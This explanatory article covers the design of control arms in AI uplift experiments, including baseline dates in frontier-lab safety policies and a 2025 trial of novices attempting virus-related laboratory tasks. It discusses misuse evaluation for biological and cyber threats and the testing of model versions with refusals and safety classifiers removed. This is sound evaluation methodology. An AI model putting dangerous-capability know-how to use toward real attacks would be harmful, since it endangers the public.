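# Choosing the control condition in AI uplift experiments

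## What the control arm does in an uplift experiment

An uplift experiment measures how much better people perform a task with help from an AI system. Researchers have run these experiments on software development, legal work, customer service and academic research. They have also used proxies for dangerous tasks to find out whether a model would help someone plan a biological attack or break into a computer network. Developers and governments use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

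An uplift experiment usually has two groups. The AI arm attempts a task with the AI system under test, and the control arm attempts the same task without it, using whatever resources the researchers allow. The control arm and its permitted resources are also called the "control condition". Uplift is the change in people's performance that access to the AI system causes, measured against a stated alternative. The control arm's resources define that alternative, so changing them changes the quantity being measured, even if the AI, the task and the participants stay the same.

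If 30% of an AI arm complete a task, that figure alone does not show how much the AI helped. Perhaps 30% of similar people would have managed with a search engine, and the AI added nothing, or perhaps none of them would have. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a protocol that volunteers without any AI system were mostly able to complete. A high score from people using AI on the same protocol would have shown little except that the protocol was easy.

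Much safety testing still produces only the equivalent of that 30%. In red-teaming, testers try to draw harmful output from a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the resulting reports because they rarely establish what a motivated person could have done with ordinary web search. As late as November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* described most evaluations as failing to compare models systematically with existing tools.

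### Why researchers assign people at random

The control arm stands in for the counterfactual, which is what the people in the AI arm would have had and done without the AI system. Researchers can't observe this directly because those people did have the system. Testing the same participants before they receive the AI is a poor substitute for a control arm, because people also improve with practice and as they come to understand the task.

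The control group can stand in for the AI group only if the two groups are alike. If participants choose whether to use AI, the curious and the technically confident will tend to choose it, and the gap between the groups will reflect those traits as well as the effect of the AI. Random assignment prevents this. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the guidance behind the main reporting standard for medical trials, points out that randomisation balances factors nobody has thought to measure as well as the known ones. It also lets statisticians calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one they observed. A small trial can still put more of the able people in one group by chance, but the confidence interval allows for this.

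The two arms must match in everything except access to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an AI arm that receives both a model and a structured workflow while the control arm receives nothing, so any gain might come from the workflow. It suggests giving the control arm a placeholder interface with the same layout but with the AI features switched off.

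With these precautions, any gap between the arms is caused by access to the AI. That gap may still not answer the question someone cares about. A randomised comparison with people who have only a textbook gives a valid causal estimate of the AI's advantage over a textbook, but the estimate may be of no use to an official who worries about people with search engines. Randomisation does not help researchers choose which control condition to use.

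### Difference and ratio

Researchers state uplift either as the difference *A* − *C*, in percentage points, or as the ratio *A* / *C*, where *A* is the share of the AI arm that succeeds and *C* is the share of the control arm that succeeds.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio. It has no units, so tasks scored by pass rate and tasks scored by time can appear on one scale, and lay readers easily understand "twice as likely". But it hides the absolute size of the change. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 16% to 80% are both fivefold, but among a hundred people who try, the first means four more successes and the second sixty-four. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by noting that a 5% increase in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% increase in fatal shark attacks. For yes-or-no outcomes, Hopewell and colleagues ask for both the ratio and the absolute difference,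 because doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the ratio. They add that the difference carries over less well to other populations, since it depends on how often people succeed unaided.

The control arm also limits how large the ratio can be. No group can have a success rate above 100%, so the largest possible ratio is 1 / *C*. If a quarter of the control arm succeed, the ratio can't exceed 4x, even if everyone with the AI succeeds. This matters for any threshold expressed as a multiple. Vaccaro and colleagues offer 5x as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team, and no AI can reach 5x against a control arm that succeeds more than 20% of the time.

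If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio of success rates becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability, meaning that the AI has turned someone incapable into a viable threat. In a small trial, zero control successes are weak evidence for that. Even if 14% of such people could do the task unaided, a control arm of 20 would contain no successes about one time in twenty. Low control scores are noisy in any small trial, and the noise affects the ratio more than the difference. With 50 people in each arm, 15 successes against 3 give a ratio of 5x and a difference of 24 points. Two more control successes would reduce the ratio to 3x but the difference only to 20 points.

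### One AI system against four controls

An invented example shows how the choice of control arm affects the measured uplift. In the AI arm, 30% of participants succeed at a task using an AI system. The researchers also run four control arms with the same task and participant pool, each with a different resource.

| The control arm has | Control arm succeeds | AI arm succeeds | Ratio | Difference |
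|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 6% | 30% | 5x | +24 points |
| Internet search | 15% | 30% | 2x | +15 points |
| An earlier AI model | 25% | 30% | 1.2x | +5 points |
| An expert adviser | 40% | 30% | 0.75x | −10 points |

All of these figures are correct, and they describe the same AI. Using only these figures, a company could issue a press release announcing a fivefold increase in dangerous capability, and a rival could issue one announcing that the model is worse than a human adviser.

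Which row matters depends on the threat actor, the kind of attacker a study is meant to represent, defined by skill, money, time and helpers. A lone person with a library card is in the same position as the textbook arm, while a well-funded group may already employ an adviser. Many trials recruit novices, participants with little or no training in the field tested. Each study sets its own cut-off, so someone who counts as a novice in one study may count as an advanced student in another.

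The search row corresponds to the most common design in safety testing, the internet-only control, in which participants may use ordinary web resources but not AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns about this design. Controls in a drug trial cannot easily obtain the drug, but controls in an AI trial can open a commercial chatbot at home. Contamination is the use of AI, or exposure to it, by people in a control arm who are meant to be without it. It usually raises the control score, which makes the uplift look smaller than it is.

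Control arms that use textbooks or AI-free search measure total uplift, the gain over a world with no modern AI models. An earlier-model control measures marginal uplift, the gain over the AI and other tools people can already get, though the measure would be complete only if the earlier model were the best help available. Alaga and Chen (2025) draw the same line between "pre-AI" and "post-AI" reference points in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. Many writers use "marginal" for both. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines marginal risk as the increase over some baseline, and its example baseline is an actor with no AI model, which gives total uplift in the terms used here.

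The tools people can already get include open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Nobody can undo that release, so these models stay in the comparison. A model that a company runs on its own computers drops out if the company withdraws it.

The word "uplift" also fits the expert row poorly, because it suggests improvement and the effect here is negative. For this reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* favours the neutral term "treatment effect". The 0.75x means that people with the AI did worse than people with a good adviser, not that the AI harmed anyone's work. The AI might still help someone who already has an adviser. To find out, the researchers would have to give both arms an adviser and add the AI to one of them.

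Comparing the two arms also doesn't show how much the people in the AI arm contributed, and it may have been little. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend adding a condition in which the AI attempts the task alone, and calculating a second ratio that divides the joint score by the better of the two separate scores. If people with search reach 15%, the AI alone 25% and the two together 30%, the uplift is 2x but the second ratio is only 1.2x. Most of the extra success would then have come from the model, with participants passing on its output.

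### What practitioners use as controls

Real studies vary about as much as the invented one. The best evidence comes from *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), for which Paskov, Wei and colleagues spent July and August 2025 interviewing 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. They approached 53 people, found through the published literature and referrals from other experts. The interviews covered 16 separate studies, of which nine were published, four were under review and three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Biology was the most common subject, with six studies, and seven of the 16 dealt at least partly with misuse by an attacker. All but one were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control. Sample sizes ran from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, or about 55 people per arm in a two-arm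 trial.

Some of these practitioners limited their control arms to basic internet search or software without AI, while others gave controls access to human experts or alternative software systems. These conditions fall in different rows of the table above, so the results are not directly comparable. Paskov and colleagues class this as a threat to construct validity, the match between what a study does and the idea it is meant to represent. A study can be randomised correctly and still have a control arm that represents the wrong alternative.

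The interviewees attributed the difficulty to the fact that a language model replaces no single earlier tool, since people add it to the tools they already use. A new drug, by contrast, can often be compared with the treatment doctors would otherwise prescribe. One expert gave the example of Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers. Programmers already had autocomplete and elaborate code editors, so those without Copilot still had these tools, some of which were themselves once called AI. A designer who writes "no AI" in the protocol therefore still has to decide, tool by tool, what the control group can use.

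The study's interviews with 16 experts show that control conditions differ widely and that the people who design them find the choice hard. The interviews are weaker evidence of how common each kind of control is, particularly inside AI companies, because 14 of the experts worked at American institutions and only one worked at an AI company. The researchers had tried several times to recruit more people from industry, but with little success.

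Paskov and colleagues also distinguish between two terms that many writers use interchangeably. A control condition is the comparison group within one study, whose participants' scores are used to identify the causal effect. A baseline is the reference point for judging uplift across studies, over time or in a company's policy, and it is often tied to a date. It may be only a phrase in a policy document, and it can shift as tools improve while the published trial stays the same. The practitioners wanted researchers to state both explicitly, describe the tools or working methods that the AI displaces, and agree on standard bundles of control resources for common settings.

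A well-run trial can still use the wrong baseline for a company's policy. Suppose the trial in the table had used search as its only control arm and reported 2x uplift. A company whose baseline is a world without AI models could use that figure directly, but a company whose baseline includes the models already on the market could not, because no one in the control arm had such a model.

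## Stating the decision and the date of the baseline

Before recruiting anyone, a designer can avoid testing against the wrong baseline by writing the sentence that the finished trial should support, with the numbers left blank, and asking whether that result would be enough to make the decision. If not, the control arm is still easy to change.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains a template for such a sentence. The template is mainly for reviewers of finished papers, on the reasoning that a claim that doesn't fit it usually goes further than the study allows. It works just as well for planning a study. The table shows each slot filled in for an invented trial.

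| Slot | Entry for an invented trial |
|---|---|
| Population and task | 200 biology undergraduates, each writing a plan for a laboratory project |
| AI access condition | Assignment to one named version of a model |
| Human outcome | Share whose plan passes an expert review |
| Estimated change, with confidence interval | +15 percentage points (4 to 26) |
| Counterfactual | Web search without AI models |
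| Study period | Two days |
| Scope | Other people, other tasks and longer projects need separate evidence |

Written as a sentence, the result would be "Among 200 biology undergraduates writing a laboratory plan, assignment to the model raised the share who passed by 15 percentage points over two days, compared with AI-free web search." Nobody has yet piloted the guidelines to see whether they improve trials, but the template requires little more than a careful reader would want to know.

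In a statement of the decision, "the model" could mean the product the public will use, which declines many dangerous requests, or the same model with those refusals removed. A trial of the public version measures the model and its safeguards together, so a trial meant to show whether the model needs safeguards should use the version without them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need special protection. Under it, evaluators test a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best supporting software they have, to estimate what a determined adversary could eventually get out of it.

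"Assignment" also matters because the estimate covers everyone the researchers gave the model to, including people who hardly opened it. The guidelines make this the main analysis and the effect on people who used the AI a secondary one. An employer deciding whether to buy licences wants the main estimate, since some staff will ignore the tool too. Someone planning an attack has a strong reason to use whatever help is available, so for misuse the effect on users may be the more accurate guide. That effect is harder to estimate, because people who choose to use the tool may differ from those who don't.

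The outcome should be a single measure, fixed in advance and matched to the decision, and the study should state the smallest effect that would matter. The study period should also suit the decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. A two-day trial can inform a judgement about that attacker only if someone justifies extrapolating from two days to a year.

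The guidelines list four options for the control condition (no tool, a placebo interface, an alternative tool or standard practice) and require researchers to justify their choice. The template has no field for a date, but it needs one because a control condition described only as "web search" changes from year to year even if the protocol stays the same. In 2021, web search returned links to pages written almost entirely by people, whereas in 2026 it often returns an answer written by an AI model.

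### Three decisions and their comparisons

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Its safety team has to decide whether the model needs stronger safeguards, and its executives have to decide whether to release it into a market that already has similar models. A government official wants to know whether AI as a whole is making attacks easier. All three might ask for "an uplift trial", but each would need a different one.

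The safety team wants to know whether the model gives people a dangerous ability they would not have without AI. To measure this total uplift, the control arm should have no access to modern AI models. The model's help is just as dangerous if a rival's chatbot provides the same help, and the team still needs to know what it is guarding.

The executives want to know what releasing the model would add to attackers' abilities. If they hold it back, attackers will still have search engines, open-weight models and whatever rival companies sell. The control arm should have these too, so that the trial measures marginal uplift.

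The official needs a different AI arm as well as a different control arm. Testing one company's model would miss what an attacker could do by switching between several companies' models, so the AI arm should have the best combination of tools publicly available at the time. The control should stay the same every year. Otherwise, the official cannot tell whether a change in the result comes from the tools or from the control.

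Some decisions need no control arm. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human intervention. No person is being helped in that case, so an uplift trial, which would measure how much Astra helps people, would not test for this capability.

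The same announcement shows how the burden of proof affects the design. OpenAI tightened its security because it could not rule the capability out, although it had not established that Astra had it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the company would likewise act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Under a rule like this, the top of the confidence interval matters more than the estimate. Suppose 20 of 50 people succeed in the AI arm and 10 of 50 in the control arm. The ratio is 2x, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.04x to 3.8x. If the company's limit is 3x, the estimate is below the limit, but the trial has not ruled out an effect above it. A designer who expects to have to rule out a capability has to plan for a much larger trial, and should write down beforehand which results would count as ruling the capability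 in or out.

### The dates in company policies

Developers of the most capable models publish thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds usually involve a comparison, and their wording has changed several times since 2023.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), a model was low-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it was about as useful as "existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines. A specimen scorecard with placeholder results sketched trials that might test this, in which experts with doctorates, and separately undergraduates, would use either a search engine alone or a search engine plus a GPT model. The framework did not specify a year for "existing", so the term's meaning changes over time. Three years later, a reader could reasonably count a dozen capable chatbots among the existing resources,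 and a model far more helpful than any textbook would then count as low-risk.

OpenAI's second version, from April 2025, fixed this by naming years. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards creating a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the 2021 baseline represents the tools people had before general-purpose chatbots.

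The 2025 framework also has a "net new" criterion, which OpenAI uses to decide which kinds of risk to track. A risk qualifies only if existing tools, without frontier AI, did not already make the harm possible at that scale, by that kind of attacker, or for that cost. OpenAI again gives 2021 as an example of the date for those tools. Excluding frontier AI explicitly helps because a 2021 date alone would not rule out all language models, as OpenAI had offered developers access to GPT-3 since 2020.

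For AI research, the baseline year is 2024. A model reaches "High" if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. That baseline includes the AI tools they were using then. The "Critical" threshold also refers to 2024. A model could reach it by cutting the time needed for a generation of model improvement to a fifth of what it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024. The cybersecurity thresholds name no year. "High" there means removing "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and "existing" is as undated there as it is in "existing resources".

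Anthropic's May 2025 policy used a 2023 baseline. It compared what an attacker with a basic background in science or engineering could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with "2023-level online resources". This phrase is harder to interpret than OpenAI's because several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, were online in 2023, and it is unclear whether they count as online resources. If they do, the baseline already includes part of what modern AI contributes.

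The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, dates the baseline in its threshold for novel weapons but no longer does so for existing ones. The threshold for existing weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and it doesn't specify a year or what those people would otherwise use. The threshold for novel weapons concerns whether the model could replace a world-leading specialist whom a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only "the best AI models as of 2023". This baseline includes AI but only up to a past date, so comparing against it gives neither total nor marginal uplift as the terms are used here.

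OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, keeps 2021 as the comparison year for its middle tier of biological and chemical risk. The tier below covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but gives no date for the comparison. Taken literally, both descriptions can fit the same model, because it might add little to a 2026 search engine that already writes AI answers and a great deal to the tools of 2021.

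| Policy | Whose performance | Compared with | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Experts and people with basic training | Existing resources, such as textbooks and search engines | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices, known biological or chemical threats | Available tools | 2021 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI's own researchers | Their own baseline | 2024 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Online resources | 2023 |
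| OpenAI, 2026 | Novices, known biological or chemical threats | Available tools | 2021 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, existing weapons | Not stated | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Well-funded expert team, novel weapons | Best AI models, as an example | 2023 |

The biological thresholds in the table use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" instead of specifying how much uplift would cross them, so a team that wants to test one has to choose a number as well as build the control arm.

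Thresholds for AI research show that a baseline can also be a rate of progress. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic estimated that effective computing power for training, counting both hardware and better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Its upper threshold was two years of that growth in one, or roughly a thousandfold. The 2026 policy instead sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. The new pace must be double both what the company would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. In July Anthropic clarified that progress would not cross the threshold if it stayed steady only because AI was making up for a slowdown that would otherwise have happened. AI would be having a dramatic effect compared with that slowdown, but the pace would match the historical record, and the threshold is meant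 to catch progress that feeds on itself and accelerates.

### A fixed past date or the present day

One reason to fix the baseline date is that small uplifts compound when each model is tested only against the one before it. Suppose 10% of novices can do a task without AI, and five successive models each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2. The rates are then 12%, 14.4%, 17.3%, 20.7% and 24.9%. No single release looks alarming, but together the five multiply the number of successful novices by about 2.5.

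The steps are also too small for ordinary trials to detect. A trial needs about 3,800 people in each arm to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 12%, far more than most uplift trials recruit. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor could publish five honest findings of "no significant uplift" while the risk more than doubled. Detecting the difference between the fifth model and the original 10% would take only about 100 people per arm.

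A present-day baseline also makes a company's result depend on what its rivals do. Suppose a model takes novices from 10% with no AI to 30%, and then a competitor releases a model without safeguards that takes them to 25%. The first company's uplift over what people can now get falls from 3x to 1.2x, although its own model has not changed and attackers are better equipped. If safeguards depend on that ratio, the company needs fewer of them because the world has become more dangerous. Anthropic gave a similar reason for using a 2023 baseline. It wanted to understand how much risk the current generation of models was creating, and a baseline that absorbed each new generation would hide that risk.

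The argument for a present-day baseline over a 2021 one is that withholding a model does not remove the other tools available to attackers in 2026. If a company delays a release to prevent a threefold increase in successful attacks, but attackers already get most of that increase from an open-weight model, the delay prevents much less than a threefold increase.

A fixed baseline also becomes less informative as models improve. Almost any strong model will eventually show a large uplift over the tools of 2021. After that, a company can use the threshold to establish that its model is dangerous, but not whether it is more dangerous than the last one. Defenders of the fixed date can answer that the threshold has by then served its purpose, which was to switch on safeguards that should stay on. That is a good answer for a safety team, but it doesn't help executives choose between two models that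 have both crossed the threshold.

A fixed date is also hard to use in practice, as Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote about its comparison with 2023. Researchers can try to rebuild an older internet, but participants will have spent years using chatbots and will remember some of what they learned.

Even a perfect reconstruction of the 2021 internet would confound the comparison, because the two arms of a trial are supposed to differ only in access to the AI. If the AI arm has the model and the 2026 internet while the control arm has the 2021 internet, they also differ in everything else that changed online in five years. Suppose the AI arm scores 30%, a control arm with today's internet minus AI scores 15%, and a control arm with the 2021 internet scores 10%. Of the 20-point gap between the AI arm and the 2021 control, 15 points come from AI and 5 come from better papers, videos and software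 that have nothing to do with AI. Most trials that claim to measure uplift over a pre-AI world use today's internet with the AI removed as the control. That is a sound way to measure total uplift, but it is not the same as "tools available in 2021", and a company whose policy names 2021 should explain why the difference is small enough to ignore.

Much of the disagreement is about which other risks a company may treat as given. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems pose relatively less risk given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. "Unavoidable" describes open-weight models better than a rival's hosted model, which the rival or a regulator could still restrict. If every developer treats the others' models as unavoidable, each can show that its own contribution is small, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. The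 same policy also includes the opposing argument that a developer that pauses alone may let its least careful competitors take the lead, which may make the world less safe.

The 2026 policy deals with this by requiring both numbers in a set order. Anthropic first assesses the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and commits to acknowledging significant risk even where its own addition is small. If it finds that the industry as a whole poses a high risk, and wants to proceed partly because its own share is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and how that affected its decision. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the chief executive can't approve the risk report without the board and a separate oversight trust. OpenAI likewise allows itself, under certain conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without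 similar ones.

This order makes sense for trials too. They should use a fixed-date baseline to judge whether a model is dangerous and to track how that changes over the years, and a present-day baseline to inform the separate decision about release. Problems arise when a company reports one figure and uses it for the other purpose. The marginal figure, measured against the present-day baseline, is more tempting to misuse because it is nearly always smaller.

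### How the baseline limits the ratio

The baseline date also limits the uplift the trial can show, because if the control arm scores *s*, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*s*. The table applies this limit to the control arms from the earlier invented example, with a 5x threshold.

| Control arm | Control score *s* | Largest possible ratio, 1/*s* | AI-arm score needed for 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks | 6% | 16.7x | 30% |
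| Internet search | 15% | 6.7x | 75% |
| An earlier AI model | 25% | 4x | 125%, impossible |
| An expert adviser | 40% | 2.5x | 200%, impossible |

Changing the control arm can therefore make a threshold ineffective by accident. Suppose a company sets its threshold with a pre-AI baseline in mind and later, for good reasons, starts giving its control arm the models already on the market. Unless it also rewrites the threshold, future models may never trigger its safeguards. The problem would be hard to spot in the published results, since each trial would show a modest ratio below 5x.

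The true limit is often lower than 1/*s*, because even excellent performers rarely get full marks. If the best score anyone achieves on a task is 80%, the limit is 0.8/*s*, so a control score *s* of 25% caps the ratio at 3.2x.

Written plans are especially prone to this, since graders usually give partial credit. Suppose graders mark plans out of 100, with 20 marks for basic things that nearly everyone gets right. If the control arm averages 25 and the AI arm averages 60, the uplift is 2.4x. Without the 20 easy marks, the averages are 5 and 40 and the uplift is 8x, even though the plans are the same and the gap is still 35 marks. A company with a 5x threshold would conclude that the model was safe under the first marking scheme and dangerous under the second.

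In 2025 Anthropic ran a controlled trial of this general kind, which measured how much AI helped people with acquisition and planning for biological weapons. It described the trial in its report on the Claude 4 models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses this trial as an example of a test that can provide valuable information but may be of limited value to outsiders who cannot examine its methods. As the arithmetic above shows, a reader who has only the ratio can't tell whether a modest figure means that the model helped little or that the control group scored so high that there was little room to improve. To judge that, the reader most needs the control group's average score, the marking scheme and a description of what the control group could use.

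Researchers can state the threshold in other ways to get around the ceiling. A difference in percentage points still has a ceiling, at 100% minus *s*. The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in each arm, has no upper limit. If the control arm scores 25% and the AI arm 75%, the ratio of success rates is 3 but the odds ratio is 9, because the odds rise from 1:3 to 3:1. Few lay readers find odds ratios easy to interpret, and many will read 9 as "nine times as likely". Researchers can also measure time. The earliest OpenAI framework defined its medium cybersecurity risk partly by whether operators saved more than a factor of two in time on key tasks. A speed-up has no comparable ceiling, because the time can keep shrinking towards zero, but it is awkward to measure when many people never finish.

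A harder task lowers *s* and raises the ceiling, but if hardly anyone in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes unstable. A small pilot of the control condition helps to find a suitable difficulty. The guidelines already recommend piloting to look for scores bunched at the top or bottom of the scale. The designer can divide the best score that seems achievable by the pilot's control score and compare the result with the threshold. If the threshold is higher, the main trial can't reach it, and the designer should change the task, the measure or the threshold before recruiting more participants.

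## Internet search as the control arm

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes an early misuse trial with an internet-only control. Testers had already drawn threat-related information out of large language models (LLMs), but a search engine might have turned up the same information, so OpenAI's researchers measured the improvement over existing resources. They recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group the internet and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

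Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives a similar reason, calling the internet the "most easily accessible alternative" to an AI model. In both Anthropic's and OpenAI's trials, the AI arm kept its web access, so the comparison measures what AI adds to search, not whether AI is better than search. Participants could ignore the model, and a few in OpenAI's AI arm never used it.

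Web access is a cheap control because it needs only a laptop and a filter to keep AI out. Luca Righetti, who helped to run a large laboratory trial in 2025, writes in a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR that the trial cost $1.9 million. A control arm with human advisers would have cost more, since giving 76 people one hour a week with an expert for eight weeks takes 608 hours of expert time.

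The web is also roughly what a lone novice has. OpenAI's researchers studied individuals because they have carried out biological attacks before and can be hard to identify. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), lone actors would mainly get information and troubleshooting help from AI, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment. A search engine also provides information, so it is the obvious alternative to a chatbot for someone working alone.

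Finally, a common control makes studies easier to compare, but differences in their tasks, scoring and participants still limit the comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates human studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift since 2023. Against web-only controls, a 2024 exercise with 15 red teams found no significant uplift. Anthropic's trial of bioweapons planning found uplift of 2.5x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.7x for Claude Sonnet 4, and a 2026 trial in which 57 novices worked on computer-based tasks found 4.2x. Because the two Claude figures come from the same trial, it is reasonable to conclude that Opus 4 helped more than Sonnet 4. The 4.2x figure does not show that the models in the 2026 trial were better than Opus 4, because the tasks, scoring and participants were all different. *Artificial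 intelligence and biosecurity* warns against comparing uplift figures directly across written tests, computer analyses and laboratory work.

### What "internet-only" leaves open

Trials that describe their control arm as "internet-only" can give it very different amounts of help. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that researchers have many degrees of freedom in designing such an arm. One is how much time participants get. OpenAI's participants had a supervised session of up to five hours, and Anthropic's had up to two days to write a plan. Participants in the trial that Righetti helped to run had 156 hours over eight weeks.

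In that trial, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do practical laboratory work. They worked at Active Site, a research non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial's published rules are unusually detailed, and the table shows what the internet arm could use.

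| Resource | Internet arm |
|---|---|
| Search engines, image search and ordinary websites | Yes, with AI features blocked |
| YouTube | Yes |
| Preprint servers, public databases, open-access journals and textbooks, online courses | Yes |
| Forums, question-and-answer sites and social media | Read-only |
| Chat rooms, messaging apps and email | No |
| Study outside the sessions | No |
| Four-hour introduction to using AI | Yes, for both arms |

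Each of these rules could reasonably have been different. Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a novice learning without outside help, so they blocked messaging and email and made access read-only. Participants could find answers already posted but not ask their own questions. Letting them write to strangers would also have made the control arm uneven, because some would have found a patient expert and others nobody.

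The rules list open-access sources but no subscription journals. Someone working alone, outside any institution, would usually lack access to those journals. But most of the participants were undergraduates, and many universities give students library logins that work from anywhere. A designer who wants to exclude paid journals should therefore state this in the rules and check that participants follow it.

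The ban on outside study kept the hours equal between the arms and let the researchers record what participants consulted. It also made participants in both arms less like a determined attacker, who would read in the evenings. More time might help the internet arm more than the AI arm if searching is a slower way to reach the same answers.

Hong and colleagues gave all participants AI training so that they would start with a similar familiarity with AI. They did this before assigning people to arms and kept the study tasks out of the exercises, so the training taught the internet arm little about the laboratory work. Neither arm had a comparable course in searching the web. Adding one would be an easy way to strengthen the control.

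An internet arm's resources also include whatever the researchers provide offline. Hong and colleagues gave both arms a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or training in the techniques. Participants knew the goal of each task and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. A trial with the same web rules that also handed out a written protocol could have a much stronger control.

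### A trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues recruited people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to the internet arm and 77 to the AI arm, which had the same web access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 and worked on their own. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each one came from.

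The trial's five tasks used low-risk materials and together modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers preregistered success at all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as the main outcome. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) succeeded at all three. The ratio is 0.79x, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24x to 2.62x, so the trial is consistent with AI greatly reducing success or more than doubling it.

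The table gives the rates for each core task and the rates the researchers had assumed for the internet arm when calculating how many people to recruit.

| Task | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, observed | AI arm, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25x |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 16% | 0.85x |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 18% | 1.54x |
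| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79x |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the gap of nearly 14 points just missed significance at the conventional 5% level (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 17 points (P = 0.025). This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because excluding the people who stopped attending partly undoes the randomisation. It also falls short of the stricter standard of P < 0.005 that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI's effects.

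The main outcome depends on only nine successes. Two more in the AI arm would have changed the result from 0.79x to about 1.2x. Hong and colleagues therefore added a Bayesian model, not planned in advance, that pools the results of all five tasks while allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. It estimates that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74x to 2.62x and about an 85% probability that the effect is positive.

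Partial progress shows the same pattern. The researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, more people reached the step in the AI arm than in the control arm. The exception was the last step of cloning, so fewer people in the AI arm completed that task. A model that only gets people further into a procedure can still matter to a safety team, because those people may eventually finish.

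Together, the results suggest that mid-2025 AI gave novices a modest advantage over the web and make a large one unlikely. The size of the advantage depends on how well people used the AI as well as on how good the web was. For example, 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photos of their work. Righetti cautions that trials like this may therefore understate how much AI could help people who have learned to use it well.

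### How well the internet arm did

Hong and colleagues used pilot simulations to estimate how many people would succeed without AI, which they needed to know before deciding how many to recruit. If success at each of the three core tasks were independent, the assumed rates would mean that about 13% of people (0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42) would complete all three. The researchers expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too, which raised the estimate to 18.8%.

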